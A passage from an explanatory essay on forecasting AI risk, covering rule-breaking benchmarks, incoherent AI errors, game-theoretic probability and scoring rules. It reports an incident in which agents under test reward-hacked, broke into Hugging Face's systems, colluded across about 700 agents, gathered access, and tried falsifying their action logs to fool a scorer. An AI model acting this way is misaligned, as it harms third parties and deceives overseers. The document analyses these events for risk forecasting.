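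The rates are weak evidence of how often models break rules in ordinary use. Real tools usually work, but Sehwag and colleagues made the safe tool fail every time. They also used simulated tools and fixed messages, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. A run could last for thirteen stages, from no pressure to the most extreme, and one lapse at any stage counted as a failure. A model with a constant 5% chance of lapsing at each stage would fail about 49% of the time, even if pressure had no effect on it. Pressure probably had an effect, since in some models over 90% of the lapses came immediately after a pressure message, but the jump from 18.6% to 46.9% may overstate it.

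PropensityBench is more useful for finding the conditions under which a model breaks rules. A forecaster applying its results to a particular company would also need to know how often the company's agents get stuck on tasks they can't finish properly.

### Failures that serve no goal

In PropensityBench the models had an aim that anyone can understand. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how far AI failures have a consistent aim at all. They gave models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average:

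error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has a squared error of 9. Its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. Someone steadily pursuing the wrong goal would look like the model that always answers 3. The researchers used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and computer code.

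On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the experiments don't settle that paper's conclusion, citing the main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reason about them. Harder questions take longer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. But they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were still more incoherent, with about the same accuracy.

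The results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it reliably.

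Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, forecasters should give less weight to scenarios in which an AI patiently carries out a plan against its makers. But they can't use the incentive filter to rule out the accidents, because those don't depend on the AI having a motive.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a high share of variance is weak evidence about whether a model will pursue goals that people don't want. If 95% of a system's error is scatter, the other 5% could still be a steady attempt to do harm. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers, replied that a model deceiving people to reach a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted result. That is true if the test gives the model a chance to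 act on the goal, but a model waiting for a better opportunity might answer a science quiz normally.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing, so their study can't show how often training gives a system the wrong goal. They expect steady errors to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because more capable models will get better at doing what they were rewarded for.

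Developers can reduce scatter by averaging several attempts. If an error of 10 consists of 8 units of variance and 2 of squared bias, averaging eight attempts reduces it to 3, because the variance falls to 1 and the bias stays the same. This works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence covers at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

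### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. No human wanted this to happen. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems, and OpenAI paused some of its training, which significantly set back its research.

People's understanding of the motive changed twice in six weeks. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an outside attacker using AI agents built on an unknown model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI believed the models had gone looking for the answers. Fatimah (2026) reported the news under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which could suggest the models had turned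 against their makers.

In August, outside investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automated scorer. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that these agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but thought the scorer would also check whether they had solved each problem in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so this effort did not improve their scores.

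An analyst who knew that the agents already had the answers would have seen no reason for them to attack anyone. The agents acted on a false belief about the scorer, as Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin acted on false beliefs about how other countries would respond.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task in a way its designers didn't intend. During training, OpenAI had sometimes unknowingly rewarded complex cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The situation resembles PropensityBench in that the agents had a strong drive to finish and no legitimate route that worked, but the systems they broke into were real.

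OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, so the incident doesn't show how its products normally behave. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT could make such intrusions more than 100 times less likely. This gives forecasters good reason to lower the probability of a similar attack by a released model, but even a much smaller chance per run can still matter when a model runs millions of times.

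The agents didn't all make the same choice. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart contacted each other, and about 700 worked together on the attack. Some refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". Another recognised that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but carried on after a fellow agent told it to go ahead. So there is no single answer to what "the model" would want. Small chances also add up across many runs, as they do across the many groups that could make a biological weapon. If each of 1,200 runs had a 1% chance of starting an intrusion, we would expect about 12 to start one, and the rest might then join them.

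The incident is also relevant to instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own problems and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. Cotra adds that some volunteered to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. Bostrom described intermediate steps of this kind. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is evidence that agents will pursue things like access and information, but not that they would do so to the point of disempowering humanity.

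Cotra is more worried, and judges that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is one investigator's impression of a trend, and these agents were trying to pass a test. But they also experimented with ways to falsify the record of their actions. They meant to deceive the scorer, though the same methods could have misled the people investigating them.

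The agents' campaign lasted for days and kept returning to the same mistaken aim, which looks more like bias than random error, although the agents also interfered with each other. This doesn't refute *The Hot Mess of AI*, since Hägele and colleagues expected consistent errors where training rewards the wrong thing.

There were warnings before July. Cheating of this kind had become more common during training, and in late May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Anyone assessing OpenBrain could ask for the same sort of evidence about Agent-4: which kinds of cheating its training has rewarded, what it does when a task is impossible, and whether reports of odd behaviour reach someone who can stop it. OpenBrain could collect this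 evidence without first working out what Agent-4 ultimately wants.

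## Lowering a scenario's probability without deleting it

An analyst who has gathered evidence about an actor's motives still has to turn it into a probability. People who trust incentives and people who expect error can use the same arithmetic and disagree only about the inputs. The figures below for OpenBrain and its rivals are invented, so only the method applies to real cases.

### Mistakes that become rarer as they cost more

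A hard filter treats an actor as certain to choose whatever is worth most to it. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a softer assumption, called quantal response. People usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, and they do so less often the more it costs them. In the usual version, the chance of an action is proportional to exp(λ × payoff), where λ measures how sensitive the actor is to differences in payoff. If an actor can either act or refrain, and acting is worth *d* less than refraining, then:

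chance of acting = 1 / (1 + exp(λ*d*))

When acting is worth 2 less than not acting, the actor has a 50% chance of acting at λ = 0, where it ignores payoffs. The chance falls to 12% at λ = 1 and 1.8% at λ = 2, but doesn't reach zero at any finite λ.

In the first version of the game between two AI laboratories, racing was worth one point more than pausing whatever the rival did, so a strict analysis gives a joint pause no chance. With quantal response at λ = 1, each laboratory pauses 27% of the time, so both pause about 7% of the time. At λ = 2, both pause 1.4% of the time. In other games the better choice depends on what the rival does, and each player has to allow for the other's mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey look for a set of probabilities in which every player responds in this imperfect way to everyone else's probabilities. As λ grows, these probabilities approach a Nash equilibrium,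 the standard solution in game theory, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

Laboratory games give good reason to prefer the softer assumption. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled ten sets of experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 observed choices. In 82% of the games, at least one person made a choice that had zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. One such choice makes the whole record impossible under the theory, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add a chance that players choose at random before they could score the theory's predictions. Even then, those predictions were on average worse than those of all five behavioural models in eight of the ten sets.

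Quantal response equilibrium, one of those five models, did better in about half the sets than models in which people think only a step or two ahead, and worse in the other half. The most accurate model overall combined the two ideas, so that people make minor mistakes more often than serious ones and also reason only a few steps about what others will do. OpenAI's directors may have reasoned too few steps ahead in 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman without expecting the staff to revolt.

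A flexible enough model can fit any data, so a good fit can be misleading. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without further assumptions about the form of people's errors, the theory is compatible with any behaviour in any game of this type. Wright and Leyton-Brown largely avoided this problem by fixing the formula in advance, estimating λ from nine-tenths of the games, and testing the predictions on the rest.

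The value of λ is harder to transfer between settings. The best value varied across McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments, according to *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (2024). It also depends on the units, since an analyst who switches from dollars to cents multiplies every payoff by a hundred and must divide λ by a hundred to get the same forecast. The participants in these experiments were mostly playing for a few cents a point, and their choices don't establish a value of λ for a company's board.

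The US Coast Guard has nevertheless used quantal response to plan patrols. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that has scheduled boats in the port of Boston since April 2011. Earlier systems of this kind assumed that a terrorist would study the patrols and always pick the best target. PROTECT allows for an attacker who picks a worse one, and in simulations its schedules performed better under uncertainty. The Coast Guard called the system a success, but the evidence came from simulations, comparisons of schedules and a team of mock attackers, so it can't show how real terrorists choose.

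An analyst who relied on this formula alone could still apply nearly a hard filter. If losing control of Agent-4 is worth 20 less to OpenBrain than keeping it, then at λ = 1 the chance that the company chooses an option that loses control is about 1 in 500 million. The formula allows for lapses by the actor but assumes that the analyst has read the actor's payoffs correctly. Analysts misread how the decision looked to the people making it both before the Soviet missiles reached Cuba and before Russia invaded Ukraine.

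### Allowing for a misread actor

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for a flaw in the argument. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

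Suppose a report that looks very solid puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. If the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening when the report is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰: no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

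Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any correction to a risk estimate close to zero raises it, because there is almost no room below it. They agree that an error in a middling estimate could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Doubt should lower an estimate close to 100%, such as a forecast that a government is certain to keep a treaty, because there is almost no room above it.

"They would never do that" is an argument about what an actor wants, and such arguments fail much more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. There is little reason to trust a guess about a chief executive's priorities more than a published paper.

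In one scenario, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 train its successor during the coming year without any human review. The analyst believes this would be against the company's interests, because review takes only a few weeks and a badly trained successor could ruin the company. The table lists the ways the analyst could be right or wrong about this, how likely each is, and how likely OpenBrain is to skip the review in each case.

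| How things stand at OpenBrain | Weight | Chance of skipping review | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst has read the company correctly | 85% | 0.5% | 0.43% |
| False beliefs: managers wrongly think Agent-4 has proved itself safe | 8% | 20% | 1.60% |
| Unusual aims: the chief executive cares more about being first than about the company's survival | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Internal breakdown: a team drops the review without telling the board | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |
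| Total | 100% | | 3.4% |

The three cases in which the analyst has misread the company contribute nearly nine-tenths of the total, although their combined weight is only 15%. Refining the numbers for those cases is therefore more useful than refining the 0.5%, since the total would still be about 3% even if the 0.5% fell to zero.

Quantal response can supply the 0.5%, since the formula gives that chance when λ*d* is about 5.3. An analyst could also get the 3.4% total from the formula alone by lowering λ*d* to about 3.4, but the two methods would then give different predictions about what deters the company. If the government doubled what OpenBrain stands to lose by skipping review, the chance under the formula alone would fall from 3.4% to about 0.1%. In the table, only the company that the analyst has read correctly responds fully. Managers who think nothing can go wrong don't expect to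 pay the penalty, and a team acting in secret may not have thought about it. If none of the three misread cases responds, the chance stays close to 3%, and the government would do better to send an inspector.

An analyst can also use the table to decide which warning signs to look for. If OpenBrain did skip the review, there would be a 47% chance that false beliefs were the reason and only a 13% chance that the analyst had understood the company correctly. Suppose a former employee then reports that managers dismissed a failed safety test, and that such a report is four times as likely if the managers hold false beliefs as in any of the other cases. The weight on false beliefs would rise from 8% to about 26%, and the total probability of a skipped review from 3.4% to 6.6%.

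### Changing the weights

Nobody should take 3.4% literally. Changing the inputs shows which conclusions depend on them.

| Change to the inputs | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% |
| Correct reading 95%, other weights cut to a third | 1.5% |
| Correct reading 70%, other weights doubled | 6.3% |
| Chances halved in the three misread cases | 1.9% |
| Chances doubled in the three misread cases | 6.3% |
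| Weights cut to a third and chances halved | 1.0% |
| Weights and chances both doubled | 12% |

The summary should give the minister a range of about 1% to 12%. That is wide, but anyone who puts the probability below 1% has to claim either that outsiders misread companies like OpenBrain less than one time in twenty, or that a misread company is still very unlikely to act. People can check these claims against past forecasts.

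The list of misreadings is incomplete, so the analyst might move five percentage points of weight from the correct reading to a residual category and give that category a 10% chance of leading to the act. This adds half a percentage point, bringing the total to about 3.9%. The residual category has no specific mechanism to reason from, so the best guide is how often past surprises had a cause missing from the analysts' lists. People tend to give this category too little weight, as seen in the fault tree experiment, so it helps to set its weight before writing the rest of the table.

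An analyst can also give less weight to the chance of a misreading by finding a second, independent argument. Ord and colleagues point out that two such arguments are less likely to fail together. If one analyst infers from OpenBrain's finances that it will keep the review, and an auditor separately confirms that the computers won't start a training run without a reviewer's signature, the scenario can happen only if both are wrong. Two analysts who have read the same press interviews don't provide this protection.

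### Many actors, many years

As with the groups that could make a biological weapon, small chances add up across actors, and they also add up across years. If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of acting in a year, the chance that at least one of them acts within *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

With a 1% yearly chance for each of five companies, the figure over ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

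Actors are rarely independent, though. At the extreme, the five companies copy each other so closely that in any year either all of them act or none does. They then amount to a single actor, and the ten-year figure falls to just under 10%. A more realistic kind of dependence comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the industry. The analyst might think it equally likely that the industry is careful, with a yearly chance of 0.1% per company, or careless, with a chance of 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one act in ten years is 5% in a careful industry and 62% in a careless one, which averages to 33%.

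For a given average probability of acting, correlation between companies makes it less likely that any of them acts but more likely that many do. If each of five companies has a 1% chance of acting in a given year, the chance that all five act is one in ten billion if they are independent and 1% if they always move together. Correlation therefore lowers the risk if a single release of a dangerous system does all the damage, and raises it if society could cope with one failure but not with five at once.

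The arithmetic also applies to hopeful scenarios. If a pause depends on all five companies keeping their word, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the pause has a 59% chance of holding.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even actors who all want the best for everyone can produce a result that most of them oppose. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. Each member estimates how good the step would be for everyone and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains random error. A harmful step therefore goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value by enough. The outcome depends on the most optimistic member, but an analyst applying an incentive filter usually imagines a typical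 one.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, members' errors in judging the value of a step follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the step's true value is −1, each member has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four members and 58% with five. Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Australia had virtually no wild rabbits before then, although many other people could have released them. Austin reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm".

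The figures assume that the members make their errors independently. If they share all their evidence and reason the same way, they all make the same error, and the chance stays at 16% however many members there are. AI companies share some evidence, since they read the same research and hire each other's staff, but each also has private test results and a different culture.

Restraint can help even without communication. A member who knows about the curse can reason that if nobody else is in favour, their own estimate is probably too high. In a version of the model where the group knows roughly how good such steps tend to be, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four members should act only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. For a step whose true value is −1, this cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from about 50% to about 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*,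 a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse affects groups whose members forget that they might be wrong, rather than every group.

Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers, and the moratorium held until a conference the following February produced guidelines. But such an agreement restrains only those who join it. If four AI companies promise to wait for a majority vote and a fifth doesn't, the fifth still has a 16% chance of going ahead.

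Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, and mention Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute about whether people should defer to a group. A forecast based on what most of the group wanted would have missed the event whether the lone actor was Ellsberg or Austin.

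### What a forecast of zero costs the forecaster

Forecasters respond to the way people score them, and a common method does little to discourage a forecast of zero. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average penalty is:

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

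Part of a forecast's expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. The forecaster's own error adds (*f* − *p*)², so a forecast of zero adds just *p*². For the OpenBrain scenario, with a true chance of 3.4%, that is about 0.0012. Answering zero to a hundred such questions would add about 0.12 in total, about half of what answering 50% to a single one would add.

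The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If an event happens after a forecast of zero, the penalty is infinite. The table shows the average extra penalty for several forecasts when the true chance is 3.4%.

| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0012 | Infinite |
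| 0.1% | 0.0011 | 0.087 |
| 1% | 0.0006 | 0.018 |
| 3.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0044 | 0.032 |

The forecaster who ruled the scenario out did better by the Brier score than the one who said 10%, but by the logarithmic score 10% was a much smaller mistake than 0.1%. Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives a similar case from weather forecasting. When the true chance is one in ten, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of one in four. Jewson thinks this is plainly wrong, because the event the first forecaster called impossible happens one time in ten, and wants meteorologists to abandon the Brier score.

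The right scoring rule depends on how people will use the forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the logarithmic score for decisions about unlikely events with a high impact. It also notes that some statisticians think this score penalises a forecaster too heavily for giving zero probability to an event that then happens, since one such mistake outweighs a thousand good forecasts. Tournament organisers can avoid this problem by refusing any forecast below, say, 0.01%, which forces forecasters to lower a scenario's probability without ruling it out.

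Forecasters can also overestimate the chance of unlikely events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 AI models to predict events in a simulated city, which the researchers could run a thousand times from the same starting point to find the true chances. On the 940 questions about rare events, the true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Under the logarithmic score used for these questions, every model would have done better by answering 5% each time. The researchers had picked questions where the true chance was 5% or less, so most errors were bound to be overestimates, and more capable models overestimated by less. Still, an analyst who asks a model for the chance of an unlikely AI scenario shouldn't assume that any error will make the answer too low.

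The choice of which forecasts to score also matters. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts get attention only after something extreme has happened. Someone who predicts disaster every year then looks better than a skilled forecaster.

Scoring forecasts isn't much use for an event that might happen once in a century, because a forecaster who gives it zero probability gets a perfect score every year until it happens. A government can't wait that long to decide which scenarios to follow, so it needs another rule.

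### When to stop tracking a scenario

Tracking a scenario means that someone watches for the warning signs, updates the estimate and keeps a plan for what to do. An analyst can reasonably stop when:

highest credible probability × harm < cost of tracking

The harm and the cost have to cover the same period as the probability. The rule uses the top of the range instead of the middle because dropping a scenario too soon is a worse mistake than keeping one too long. If an analyst keeps a scenario that should have been dropped, a year's work is wasted, but the next review can correct the mistake. An analyst who drops a scenario too soon also stops collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

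For the OpenBrain scenario, the highest credible probability was 12%. If skipping the review would do $10 billion of damage on average, the product is $1.2 billion a year. A quarter of an analyst's time costs perhaps $50,000 a year, so the scenario stays, and it would stay even at 1%. A story in which a rival's chatbot insults a foreign president and starts a trade dispute might have a highest credible probability of 0.01% and a harm of $100 million. The product is $10,000, which is less than the analyst's time costs, so the analyst can drop that scenario.

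At a cost of $50,000 a year, the probability at which a scenario becomes too small to track depends only on the harm:

| Harm | Drop the scenario if its highest credible yearly probability is below |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.05% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 200,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 20 million |

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In his view, someone who wants to set aside a catastrophic risk therefore needs a far stronger case than someone who wants to keep looking at it, and has to consider the chance of being wrong.

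Tracking a scenario should require a much lower probability than taking major action against it. A 1% chance may justify an analyst's time without justifying a ban, and Kent's complaint about worst-case estimates applies mainly to people who treat a reason to track a scenario as a reason to take major action.

A scenario dropped under this rule keeps some probability, which the analyst adds to the residual category. The analyst also writes down what would bring the scenario back, such as a new capability or a change of chief executive. The rule should be applied to groups of scenarios as well. A thousand independent scenarios with a 0.01% chance each have almost a 10% chance of producing at least one event, so an analyst who drops them one by one could discard a large risk without noticing. If many of them would show the same early signs, one person can watch for all of them with little extra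 work.

### If the weights are guesses

The calculation depends on made-up numbers such as 8% and 20%, but a hard filter also depends on made-up numbers. The filter gives the analyst's reading of OpenBrain a weight of 100% and the act a probability of zero. Those are the least plausible values anyone could choose, and they go uncriticized mainly because nobody writes them down.

Price replies that risk managers often have to get probabilities from experts' judgement. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group had data from a large trial. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in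 disaster, so the engineers' rough figure was much closer to the actual rate. Expert guesses about AI may be worse, since *Challenger*'s engineers had designed the part that failed and nobody has comparable knowledge of a system like Agent-4.

Rough numbers are enough when the decision is the same across the whole credible range, as it was for OpenBrain. If the range runs from 1%, where the analyst would drop the scenario, to 12%, where they would keep it, the analyst has learned which weights need more research. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that crude estimates of an argument's reliability can change how people should read a risk calculation.

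A greater danger is that analysts will adjust the weights until they get the total they wanted. They should fix the weights before calculating the total, and have somebody else set the chances. They should also record how often each kind of misreading mattered, so that after a few dozen cases the 8% is no longer a pure guess.

### If extreme harms swamp the rule

The second, more serious complaint is that if the harm is large enough, probability times harm exceeds any cost, however silly the story. In Pascal's mugging, an extreme version of this problem, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a disaster so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. Putting a finite figure on human extinction doesn't help much. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million puts the harm at $80 quadrillion. The rule would then keep every extinction story with a yearly probability above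 about one in 1.6 trillion, and nobody can tell which stories meet that threshold.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry and answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He adds that the worry hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny". The 2022 tournament supports him, since even the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. But his answer covers the general risk and gives an analyst no way to choose among hundreds of specific extinction scenarios, most of which no expert has examined.

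A better version of the rule counts only the harm that tracking could prevent:

highest credible probability × harm × share of the harm that tracking could prevent < cost of tracking

If watching OpenBrain would avert a tenth of the $1.2 billion in expected damage, the benefit is $120 million, and the scenario is still easily worth tracking. For the stranger's threat, the share averted is close to zero, because there is nothing to watch for and no preparation would help. The same is true of many exotic scenarios. An analyst who can't name any observation that would raise or lower a scenario's probability can't track it, however harmful it would be.

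This change only partly solves the problem, because a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be enormous, and the share is one more guess. The analyst should therefore decide which scenarios to track by comparing them, instead of judging each one alone. A team with time to follow twenty scenarios has to rank them by the harm it could prevent for each dollar, which means comparing a story with an invented probability of one in a trillion to others that have a documented route and visible warning signs. The team can also limit how much of its budget goes to stories whose rank depends entirely on the size of the harm. The limit is arbitrary, and people who worry most about extinction will want it set higher, but it leaves the probabilities alone, so nobody has to claim that a scenario is impossible in order to stop working on it.
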